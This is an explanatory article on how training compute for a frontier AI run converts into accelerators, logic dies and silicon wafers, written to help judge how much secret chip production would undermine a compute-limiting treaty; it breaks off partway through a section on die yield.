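# How many chip wafers it takes to build a frontier-scale AI training cluster

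## What links a training run to a silicon wafer?

A compute-limiting treaty is an international agreement that caps AI training or the computing hardware that a party may hold or use unmonitored. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have drafted several, and each draft raises the same practical question: if a state joined, opened its existing hardware to inspection, and then made more chips in secret, how many silicon wafers would it have to process before the limit became ineffective?

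Four conversions link the arithmetic that the treaty limits to the silicon wafers that a chip factory processes. The mathematics is no harder than multiplication and division, but companies publish few of the inputs, so outsiders have to estimate the rest.

### Training compute and the machines that supply it

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists largely of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's output. Each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications. One such operation on numbers with fractional parts is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total for a whole run is its training compute. FLOP/s means operations per second, so it relates to FLOP as speed does to distance. A treaty may cap either. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training compute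 of that year's most powerful systems at roughly 10^25 FLOP. The frontier-scale run assumed here, 5×10^26 FLOP, is fifty times larger.

Advocates of counting a training run's arithmetic operations admit that it is a second-best choice. The most detailed draft treaty is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a halt to progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can predict a new model's abilities with confidence before training it, whereas the number of operations is fairly easy to define and measure.

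Developers run this arithmetic on accelerators, which are processor packages built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C. Because accelerators differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the amount of any accelerator that matches one H100's peak speed at a stated numerical precision. The precision matters because chips work faster on less precise numbers. Scher and colleagues use the same unit because they consider speed more important for training than a chip's other properties, including memory. No accelerator sustains its peak speed through a real run, since chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic.

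Three cluster sizes are useful reference points for counting wafers. About 150,000 H100-equivalents could complete the 5×10^26 FLOP run in roughly 100 days. A cluster of 500,000 would match the hidden project in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's entire fleet amounted to 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

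### From wafer to accelerator

An accelerator is assembled from parts made on different production lines. One or more logic dies, which are rectangular pieces of silicon, do the computing. Stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to them and supply data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two. The most important version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes most of the world's advanced logic dies. CoWoS places logic and memory side by side on a thin silicon layer full of wiring. Conventional packaging cannot make the connections dense enough, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). An H100 has one logic die surrounded by six memory stacks, of which the common versions use five. An Ascend 910C has two logic dies.

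Each logic die starts as a small part of a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. A chip factory, or fab, builds up the circuits on the wafer layer by layer. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares the process to photography. For each layer, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, develops the image, and etches the material that the developed pattern leaves bare. The full sequence takes hundreds of steps.

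Nearly all of those steps process the whole wafer at once, so every die on it advances together. The industry therefore measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of blank wafers it begins processing, rather than in chips. A wafer's cycle time is how long it spends in the fab. A fab also works at a particular process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with a name such as 3 nm, 5 nm or 7 nm. A smaller number means denser circuits, and so more computing from the same area of silicon.

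The finished wafer usually goes to another site, where machines cut it into dies and test them. Some dies fail because contamination or a malfunctioning tool at any of those hundreds of steps can ruin them. The share that works well enough to use is the die yield. More dies are lost in packaging. When the joining step fails, manufacturers scrap the good logic die and the memory attached to it, as Epoch AI notes in the method behind its component estimates. Compute per wafer is the computing power that remains after all these losses, measured in H100-equivalents per wafer started.

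Here, "wafer" alone means a logic wafer. Memory makers also build HBM on wafers, and TSMC counts its packaging capacity in wafers, so a news report of "wafers per month" may refer to any of the three.

### The chain of conversions

The table sets out the four steps, with a letter for each quantity.

| Conversion | In symbols | What governs it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (C) to accelerators (N) | N = C ÷ c | c: the useful FLOP that one accelerator performs during the run |
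| Accelerators (N) to good dies (D) | D = N × d ÷ p | d: logic dies in each accelerator; p: the share of packages that survive packaging |
| Good dies (D) to wafers started (W) | W = D ÷ g | g: good dies from each wafer started |
| Wafers started (W) to months (M) | M = W ÷ s | s: wafer starts per month that the fab gives to these dies |

Substituting each line into the next gives the whole chain at once:

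M = (C × d) ÷ (c × p × g × s)

The useful work of one accelerator, c, depends on its peak speed, its utilisation and the length of the run, so a state willing to train for a year needs fewer chips than one in a hurry. The number of good dies per wafer, g, depends on die size and yield. The terms in the denominator are multiplied together, so errors in them compound. If the true values of g and s are each half of what an inspector believes, the state needs four times as many months as the inspector calculates.

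The last line also gives the duration of production, not a delivery date. A fab that starts its first wafer today finishes it one cycle time later, and the chips must then be packaged and tested. Epoch AI assumes about ten weeks (range eight to fourteen) between finishing a logic wafer and shipping the accelerators made from it.

The chain can be calculated in either direction. A planner starts from a training run and works out how many wafers it needs. An inspector is more likely to start with wafers that a fab cannot account for and multiply by compute per wafer to find out what cluster they could have become. An inspector without access to production records may still be able to put a ceiling on s in the table, because Wasil and colleagues suggest that a fab's floor area, or its number of lithography machines (the machines that print the patterns), sets an upper bound on how many chips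 it can make.

### Why treaty proposals track chip production

Most of the case for governing AI through hardware goes back to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists four properties that make compute convenient to govern. Large clusters are detectable because they need thousands of special chips and a lot of electricity. Hardware is excludable because a government can withhold a physical chip far more easily than an algorithm. Compute is also quantifiable, and a few firms dominate several key steps in its supply chain. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise ranks computing power among the most promising points for checking what AI developers are doing.

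Checks on AI chips should probably begin at the data centre for the largest sites, but small sites are easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a site with 5,000 H100s. It would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and a determined state could plausibly hide it. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips, and developers are getting better at training one model across separate locations. Inspectors would also have to deal with hundreds or thousands of data centres. The great majority do little or no AI work, and some run classified government networks that no state will readily show to foreigners. By comparison, the paper counts fewer than 20 fabs that matter for AI chips.

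Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reach a similar view in *How to Catch a GPU*. They divide verification into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips outside it. They judge the search for hidden chips the hardest, because satellites detect facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more but may well miss smaller ones. The 10,000 figure rests on a single piece of open research, as they acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. If control of production brings every new chip under monitoring, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

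The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at fabrication, cover logic dies and HBM as well as testing, packaging and assembly, and follow each chip until it is installed in a declared facility. Production that inspectors cannot track would have to stop. The draft also allows a cap on the total number of AI chips made each year, to guard against breakout, a rush to build superintelligence before anyone can intervene. It treats chip-making equipment more strictly than chips because an AI chip is useful for a few years, while a fab can keep producing for many. A state that built fabs as a member and then withdrew would therefore be a lasting problem. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists similar measures, including surveillance to detect new fabs being built and inspections to confirm that existing ones stay under a maximum output.

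All of these proposals depend on the supply chain being narrow. TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that the newest process nodes require. Scher and colleagues caution that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips. This matters a great deal for the wafer question, because states with their own fabs are the most able to make chips in secret.

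### How chips could go unreported

Undeclared production means making chips without reporting them to the treaty's inspectors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes three ways to do this and matches each with methods that nuclear inspectors have used or could adapt.

A declared fab could make more chips on its registered machines than it admits. To detect this, Baker suggests putting instruments on the machines or their power supply, tracking the fab's purchases of materials, and continuously monitoring whatever leaves the site. The last of these has a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors stood at factory gates and could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, outgoing vehicles. Chips are harder to monitor than missiles because they are small, hard to identify from the outside, and made in factories that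 also make other products. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading American designers of AI chips used only about a tenth of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, with phones, computers and networking equipment among the other uses. At a fab with that mix, a 1 per cent discrepancy in the total wafer count would equal 10 per cent of its AI production.

A declared fab could also contain undeclared machines, perhaps in a part of the building that inspectors never see. Inspectors could guard against this by checking the layout against the design plans, searching the site, and monitoring the equipment that goes in.

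The remaining route is an undeclared fab. Inspectors can't be posted at a site they don't know about, so they depend on satellites and other intelligence to detect construction, on the sales records of firms that supply fabs, and on the right to demand a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. Baker treats the diversion of chips after production, for instance from a warehouse or a lorry, as a separate problem. Diversion hides chips without adding to the number of wafers.

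The nuclear record suggests that undeclared facilities deserve the most worry. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under standard international safeguards. But the same safeguards repeatedly failed to reveal facilities that states had never declared, which were exposed mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies. Chips may be easier to monitor in one respect. Koopmanschap and Barten hold that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to remain true for some years. Their argument covers only frontier chips, though, and they accept that secret fabs become more feasible as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. Chips on an older process node are easier to make, but more wafers are needed for the same compute.

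Secretly made chips might add to an existing stock of chips that are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. They think about a million would remain unaccounted for even after further work. Whatever that stock is worth in H100-equivalents, it is large enough to matter beside clusters of 150,000 or 500,000.

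The concern here is how many wafers a given cluster takes and how long a fab of a given size would need to process them, not how a state might build, equip or staff a hidden fab.

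## How many accelerators does frontier training take?

The first step is to convert training compute into a number of accelerators. This requires a definition of "frontier-scale", which can refer to the largest single training run, the largest data centre, or all the chips that a leading company uses. In late 2026, these quantities differ greatly.

### The frontier in late 2026

Until September 2026, the largest known training run was that of Grok 4, from xAI (now SpaceXAI). The reference run is sized to match Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, about 5×10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since overtaken it. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article, puts Astra's training at nearly 10^27 operations, more than 50 million times as many as GPT-1 took in 2018. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare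 un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) attributes these numbers to Epoch AI's estimates.

The big developers do not publish these totals, so estimates can be far off. Epoch AI labels its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative. For the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it relied on Anthropic's comments that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and could only narrow the compute to between 1.1×10^25 and 1.0×10^26 FLOP.

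OpenAI has disclosed enough about Astra's hardware to allow a rough check of the compute estimate. The company used more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, Nvidia's type of accelerator) at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that they were Grace Blackwell chips, as PC Gamer reported in *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts one GB200, a Grace Blackwell chip, as 2.53 H100-equivalents. If all the chips were GB200s, the cluster amounted to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for the Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, in the first months of 2026. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster would take just under four months to perform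 10^27 FLOP. That is a plausible length for a training run, so the chip count is consistent with the compute estimate.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of four to six. But the largest known total only doubled between the release of Grok 4 in July 2025 and that of Astra fourteen months later, whereas the trend would have multiplied it by more than six. Unreleased models may be larger. Transformer reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers have also been spending heavily on experiments to find more efficient training methods.

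A run of 5×10^26 FLOP is therefore about half the record. It is a reasonable yardstick for a treaty because a model trained with that much compute would be far beyond most existing models. The first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027. Using Astra as the yardstick instead would double the accelerator counts.

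Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or slightly more than tripled each year. xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis was the largest in September 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Meta's Prometheus site reached about 760,000 in May 2026. Based on construction schedules, Epoch AI projects that several sites, including Colossus 2 and Abilene, will have 1 million or more in the second half of 2026. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, with roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion. The smallest reference cluster, at 150,000 H100-equivalents, is closer in size to Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in China, which had about 130,000 in January 2026.

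A leading company's fleet is larger still, because it spans many sites. Epoch AI estimates the size of OpenAI's fleet from its power capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity over time: about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's fleet grew in line with Nvidia's overall sales mix. An H100, with its share of the server and other computing equipment, draws about 1,450 watts, so a gigawatt supports about 690,000 of them. A gigawatt of GB200s supplies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had both kinds, and the model's central estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

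Part of that interval comes from uncertainty about what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt. Epoch AI gives a 10 per cent chance that the company included cooling and other overheads, which would mean it had fewer chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

The other large developers had less at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's central estimates: 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. OpenAI's fleet had roughly quadrupled in each of the previous two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecast similar growth for 2026, to about 7 million by the end of the year. The 1.7 million cluster therefore represents a leading company's fleet a year ago. Growth at that rate cannot continue indefinitely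 unless factories are built faster, because the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### From operations to accelerators

The formula for the first conversion is:

N = C ÷ (P × u × T)

As before, N is the number of accelerators and C is the training compute. We now write c, the useful work of one accelerator, as the product of its peak speed in FLOP/s (P), its utilisation (u) and the length of the run in seconds (T).

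For the reference run, C is 5×10^26 FLOP. An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s, or roughly 10^15. At 40 per cent utilisation, it performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, in which one H100 completes about 3.5×10^21 operations. Dividing 5×10^26 by that gives about 145,000 accelerators. The reference cluster has 150,000, which leaves a few thousand spares for breakdowns.

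The run takes about 14.5 million H100-days of chip time, which a developer can supply with many chips for a short time or fewer chips for longer.

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change to the base case | Accelerators needed |
|---|---|
| None | 145,000 |
| Training compute of 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 |
| Training compute of 10^27 FLOP (about GPT-6 Astra) | 289,000 |
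| Utilisation of 50 per cent | 116,000 |
| Utilisation of 30 per cent | 193,000 |
| Utilisation of 15 per cent | 386,000 |
| Peak speed of 2×10^15 FLOP/s (8-bit arithmetic) | 72,000 |
| Run of 30 days | 482,000 |
| Run of 300 days | 48,000 |

Forty per cent utilisation may be too high for a state that breaks a treaty. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the same formula to estimate what two Chinese companies paid for their training runs, and assumed 15 to 35 per cent for the main phase of training. They chose a low range because they modelled the runs on the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. A state making its own accelerators in secret could well face the same limits, or worse ones, especially if it split the cluster between several hidden sites. At 15 per cent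 utilisation, it would need more than two and a half times as many chips as in the base case.

A violator that trains for 300 days at 20 per cent utilisation needs about 96,000 accelerators, because the lower utilisation cancels part of the benefit of the longer run.

### Why precision changes the count

A computer stores each number in a fixed quantity of binary digits, or bits. A 16-bit number can be more precise than an 8-bit number, but 8-bit arithmetic needs less circuitry, so the same chip can do more operations each second. An H100's peak speed is about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic.

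A developer that could train entirely in 8-bit numbers, at the same utilisation, would need half as many chips for the same number of operations. Few developers would get the full reduction, because rounding errors accumulate over a long run and developers who train in 8-bit numbers usually keep the most sensitive steps at a higher precision. Denain and Wu used the 8-bit speed only where a developer had said that it trained that way, which applied to one model, MiniMax-M2, in their sample of MiniMax and Z.ai models. Using 16-bit arithmetic as the base case may therefore overstate the number of chips a skilled developer needs.

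Precision also affects how different makes of chip compare, which makes "H100-equivalent" ambiguous. Epoch AI (2026) divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. If the chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead. By this measure, Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

A hypothetical accelerator that reaches 800 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and has no 8-bit mode counts as 0.81 of an H100 when both run in 16-bit. Under Epoch AI's rule it counts as 0.40, because the rule compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed. A stock of 200,000 such chips would be 162,000 H100-equivalents by the 16-bit comparison, enough for the reference run, but 81,000 under Epoch AI's rule. The higher figure is the better guide if the developer plans to train in 16-bit, and the lower one is better if rivals with H100s are training in 8-bit.

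The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic hardly matters when comparing Nvidia's recent chips. The H100 and the GB200 both run about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so the ratio of their speeds is roughly 2.5 either way. The cluster figure of 150,000, which comes from a 16-bit calculation, can therefore be compared with the fleet figure of 1.7 million, which Epoch AI counted in 8-bit terms. The choice causes problems mainly for older or less conventional designs, including some that a state might produce for itself.

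Even a single organisation may need both conventions. Epoch AI measures data centres by 8-bit speed, but its analysis *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) uses 16-bit speed instead, to match how OpenAI trained GPT-4. A treaty that caps hardware in H100-equivalents would have to specify the precision and how to treat chips that don't support it. The wafer arithmetic below compares chips by 16-bit speed.

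### How long could a run last?

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed 100-day training time, because a violator willing to train for 300 days would need only a third of the chips, and so a third of the wafers.

Epoch AI estimates that the time spent on training has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, based on 38 frontier language models released since 2020. It also argues that the trend should stop, because runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Its median estimate of the limit is 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, developers would reach that limit around May 2027.

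The reason is that a developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can gain by waiting for better chips and methods before starting. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. At those rates, a dollar spent on training a year from now is worth about four times as much as one spent today (3 × 1.35 = 4.05).

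A simple version of the calculation reproduces the limit. Let L be the length of the run in years. A longer run does more arithmetic, in proportion to L, but it must start earlier, with chips and methods that are worse by a factor of 4.05^L. The developer therefore wants to maximise L ÷ 4.05^L, which peaks at L = 1 ÷ ln(4.05) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, where ln is the natural logarithm. Beyond this length, starting another month earlier loses more through outdated chips and methods than it gains in extra arithmetic.

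A treaty that froze a violator's rivals would not necessarily remove this argument, which depends on how fast the violator's own options improve. A developer without rivals would still prefer to wait if waiting made its chips and methods four times as productive each year. But a treaty could slow that improvement considerably. A hidden fab that stays on the same process node will make much the same chip next year as this year. Algorithms would also improve more slowly if the treaty stopped other countries from running large experiments and publishing what they learned, since the violator would have to make every discovery itself.

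The table applies the same formula to slower rates of progress. The rates below the first row are illustrative. The last column shows how many H100s would complete 5×10^26 FLOP in the time allowed, at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly gain from hardware | Longest run worth making | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.35× | 8.6 months | 55,000 |
| 3× | None | 10.9 months | 44,000 |
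| 2× | None | 17 months | 27,000 |
| 1.5× | None | 30 months | 16,000 |

If nothing improves at all, the formula sets no limit.

Freezing hardware alone makes little difference, because most of the benefit of waiting comes from algorithms. A treaty that also slowed algorithmic research would have the unwanted side effect of making very long runs on small clusters worthwhile. The figure in the last row is uncomfortably close to Koopmanschap and Barten's satellite detection threshold of about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

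A violator would have good reasons not to let a run last two and a half years. Every extra month gives inspectors, satellites and informers more time to find the project. Hardware wears out, and replacements would have to come from the same secret supply. If a choice made at the start proved wrong, the violator would lose years. The chips might also arrive in batches. Epoch AI believes that engineers can add chips to a run in progress, which would let a violator begin with the first batch instead of waiting for the whole cluster.

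A 300-day training run seems a reasonable assumption for a patient violator. It lies within Epoch AI's interval even without a treaty, and the freeze on rivals can only make it more attractive. So 150,000 accelerators is too high a minimum for a run of 5×10^26 FLOP. The minimum is probably nearer 50,000, if the violator already knows exactly what to train.

### What the final run leaves out

The formula covers only the final run, which produces the finished model. Before that run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data, and often trains models that it never releases. Runs can also fail. According to Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has said that experiments are essential before a long and costly run because the company needs to be sure that its method is right.

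Denain and Wu estimated what share of a company's spending on research compute goes to final training runs. They studied MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, because both disclosed this spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the training compute of each company's released models, converted it into chip-hours with the formula above, and priced each hour at $1.50 to $3.00. They assumed a one-quarter lag between the spending and the models' release. They compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2024. The last column of the table is the inverse of the share.

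| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total spending per dollar of final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent | $10.40 |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3 per cent | $8.10 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6 per cent | $4.40 |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Without them, it falls to about 12 per cent. Denain and Wu regard that as a lower bound because they could not also remove the research that went into Hailuo. Z.ai's spending figure covers only computing that it bought from other firms, so its true share may be lower than 12.3 per cent. The error bars are wide for all three companies.

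Denain and Wu also warn that they measured spending, not operations. Chips sit idle more during research than during a final run, both between experiments and while engineers fix faults, so research's share of the operations is probably smaller than its share of the budget. Spending is still the more useful measure for counting wafers, because idle chips also have to be manufactured. If an hour of chip time costs about the same for research as for the final run, the last column also shows how many chip-hours the whole programme needs for each chip-hour of the final run.

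The reference run takes 14.5 million H100-days, so the full programme would take 64 million at MiniMax's ratio and about 150 million at OpenAI's. Completing it in one year would require between 175,000 and 413,000 accelerators in continuous use. A cluster of 500,000, the size of the hidden project in *AI 2040*, could complete the programme at OpenAI's ratio in about ten months. The 150,000-accelerator cluster would need more than a year even at MiniMax's ratio.

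A violator might need less research than this, because it could copy. Ideas spread through publications and rumour, and a developer can train its model on the output of a better one, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose. If copying saves research, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the matter. A state that already had experienced researchers and a recent training recipe when it joined a treaty would be in a stronger position than either company, at least for its first model. It could also run some of its small experiments on declared hardware if the treaty allowed research below a certain size.

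Reinforcement learning pushes the count back up. In this later stage of training, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which uses chips much less efficiently than the main phase of training. Denain and Wu put utilisation during generation at 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix.

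Suppose a fifth of the reference run's 5×10^26 FLOP goes into reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation, and the rest into ordinary training at 40 per cent. Reinforcement learning then takes as much chip time as ordinary training, and the 100-day run needs about 231,000 accelerators instead of 145,000. Generating attempts requires less communication between chips than ordinary training, so a violator could more easily spread this part of the work over small, scattered sites.

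Finally, a state that builds a secret model presumably wants to use it. OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but it had around a billion users. A hidden project has no public to serve, and it can run the model on the training cluster once training ends. How many additional chips it would want depends on what the model is for. Answering questions from a few thousand officials would take almost none, but a state that ran many thousands of copies day and night on AI research could use as many accelerators as its fabs could make.

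## How many wafers does it take to make those accelerators?

Each H100 contains one logic die, so a cluster of 150,000 needs 150,000 good dies, plus about 4,600 more to replace those lost in packaging. The number of good dies per wafer, g in the chain of conversions, is the number of candidate dies that fit on it (K) multiplied by the die yield (Y):

g = K × Y

Simple geometry gives K to within about 10 per cent. The yield, Y, is much less certain because fabs rarely publish it, and it accounts for most of the uncertainty in the wafer count. The base case is the H100, which TSMC makes on a version of its 5 nm process. Nvidia's newer Rubin accelerators, made mainly on a 3 nm process, provide a check on the result.

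### Fitting dies onto a wafer

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². The H100's die covers 814 mm², according to NVIDIA (2022), so the wafer has enough for 86 dies by area alone. A fab gets fewer because the dies are rectangular and the wafer is round, so any die that overlaps the edge is incomplete and unusable.

Engineers usually estimate the loss with a formula. One common version, which appears in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026), is:

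K = π(w ÷ 2)² ÷ A − πw ÷ √(2A)

Here w is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second divides the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die, which gives a rough count of the dies lost around the edge. For the H100, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or 63 whole dies.

Fabs also cannot make reliable circuits right up to the rim. Epoch AI allows for a 3 mm loss at the edge, which reduces the usable diameter to 294 mm. The same formula then gives 83.4 − 22.9 = 60.5, or 60 whole dies, which is the value of K in the base case.

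Sixty dies per wafer is probably a little low. A lithography machine can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 mm at once, so the H100's 814 mm² die has to be between 24.7 and 26 mm wide. *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for estimating chip costs that counts dies by placing them on the wafer in a grid, since a saw normally cuts straight across the whole disc. About 65 rectangles of the H100's size fit in such a grid inside a 294 mm circle. Test structures take up some of that space, so the true number may lie between 60 and 65. The error from using 60 is less than 10 per cent, which is small compared with the uncertainty about yield.

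Large dies leave more of a wafer unused than small ones. Sixty H100 dies cover 69 per cent of its surface, whereas dies of 100 mm² would cover about 87 per cent. Large dies are also more likely to contain a defect.

### Defects and die yield

Fabs measure cleanliness by defect density (D₀), the average number of defects per square centimetre. The H100's die covers 8.14 cm², so at a density of 0.1 it has an average of 0.8 defects.

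If defects land at random and independently of one another, the share of dies with none follows the Poisson formula:

Y = e^(−A × D₀)

AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* reports that TSMC's 7 nm process had reached 0.09 defects per square centimetre three quarters after high-volume production began. The 5 nm process had a lower defect density at the same stage. At 0.09 defects per square centimetre, the 60 H100-sized dies on a wafer have about 44 defects among them. Some dies have more than one defect, and the formula predicts that 48 per cent, or 29 dies, have none.

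In practice, defects tend to cluster. A scratch or a faulty tool can leave many flaws close together, and a second defect on a die that is already dead does no further harm. For the same average density, clustering therefore leaves more dies intact than the Poisson formula predicts. Two other formulas allow for this. Murphy's formula, which *Theseus* (2024) uses to model very large chips, treats the defect density as varying from place to place:

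Y = [(1 − e^(−A × D₀)) ÷ (A × D₀)]²

The negative binomial formula, common in recent work on chip costs, has an adjustable clustering parameter, α:

Y = (1 + A × D₀ ÷ α)^(−α)

A small α means that defects cluster strongly, and as α grows the result approaches the Poisson yield. *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) quotes an α of 10 for a 7 nm process, while *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* uses values from 2 to 5 for 28 nm. The table applies all three formulas to the H100's die, with α set to 3.

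| Defects per cm² | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| 0.09 | 48% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 24% | 27% |

The choice of formula hardly matters when defect density is low, but at 0.20 defects per square centimetre, the negative binomial formula predicts nearly 40 per cent more good dies than the Poisson formula.

The base case assumes a die yield of 60 per cent, which corresponds to a defect density of 0.06 to 0.07. TSMC could plausibly have reached that level on its 5 nm process, which has been in volume production since 2020. The yield estimate also depends on whether published defect densities include harmless defects. Graening and colleagues count only defects that land on a critical part of the die, which they put at 67 per cent of the area for a 5 nm chip. If TSMC's figure of 0.09 also included harmless defects, the same adjustment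 would raise the H100's Poisson yield from 48 to 61 per cent.

A state building its own fab should not expect to match TSMC's low defect rates. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*, TSMC's 2 nm process had fewer defects two quarters before mass production than its 3, 5 and 7 nm processes had at that stage. A secret fab would lack TSMC's decades of experience and the many customers' chips it can learn from.

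AnandTech describes anything below 0.5 defects per square centimetre as usually good. At 0.5, a die of 100 mm² has a yield of about 61 per cent, so a fab with that density could be adequate for phone chips. The same fab could be nearly useless for H100s, because their larger die would have a yield of 2 per cent by the Poisson formula or 8 per cent by the negative binomial one.

A fab with that problem could make smaller dies and join several of them in one package. Graening and colleagues tested this on a hypothetical 800 mm² processor, assuming 0.5 defects per square centimetre. On a 3 nm process, they found that the cheapest arrangement was nine dies of 88 mm² each. By the simple Poisson formula, about 64 per cent of these dies would work, compared with 2 per cent of single 800 mm² dies. However, the small dies have to exchange data across the package, which takes extra circuitry and power,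 and the packaging is harder. Even so, an inspector cannot conclude that a fab is unable to produce AI accelerators in quantity just because it is bad at making large dies.

### Using dies that are partly broken

The formulas above count perfect dies, but dies with some defects can also be sold. The complete H100 design has 144 identical processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, and NVIDIA enables only 132 of them in the fastest version, the SXM5. The company can switch off defective units, so a die with a few broken units performs just as well as a flawless one.

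A small change to the Poisson formula shows how much this helps. Let r be the share of the die's area in which a defect does no lasting harm because the chip has a spare. Only defects in the rest of the die are fatal, so the yield becomes:

Y = e^(−(1 − r) × A × D₀)

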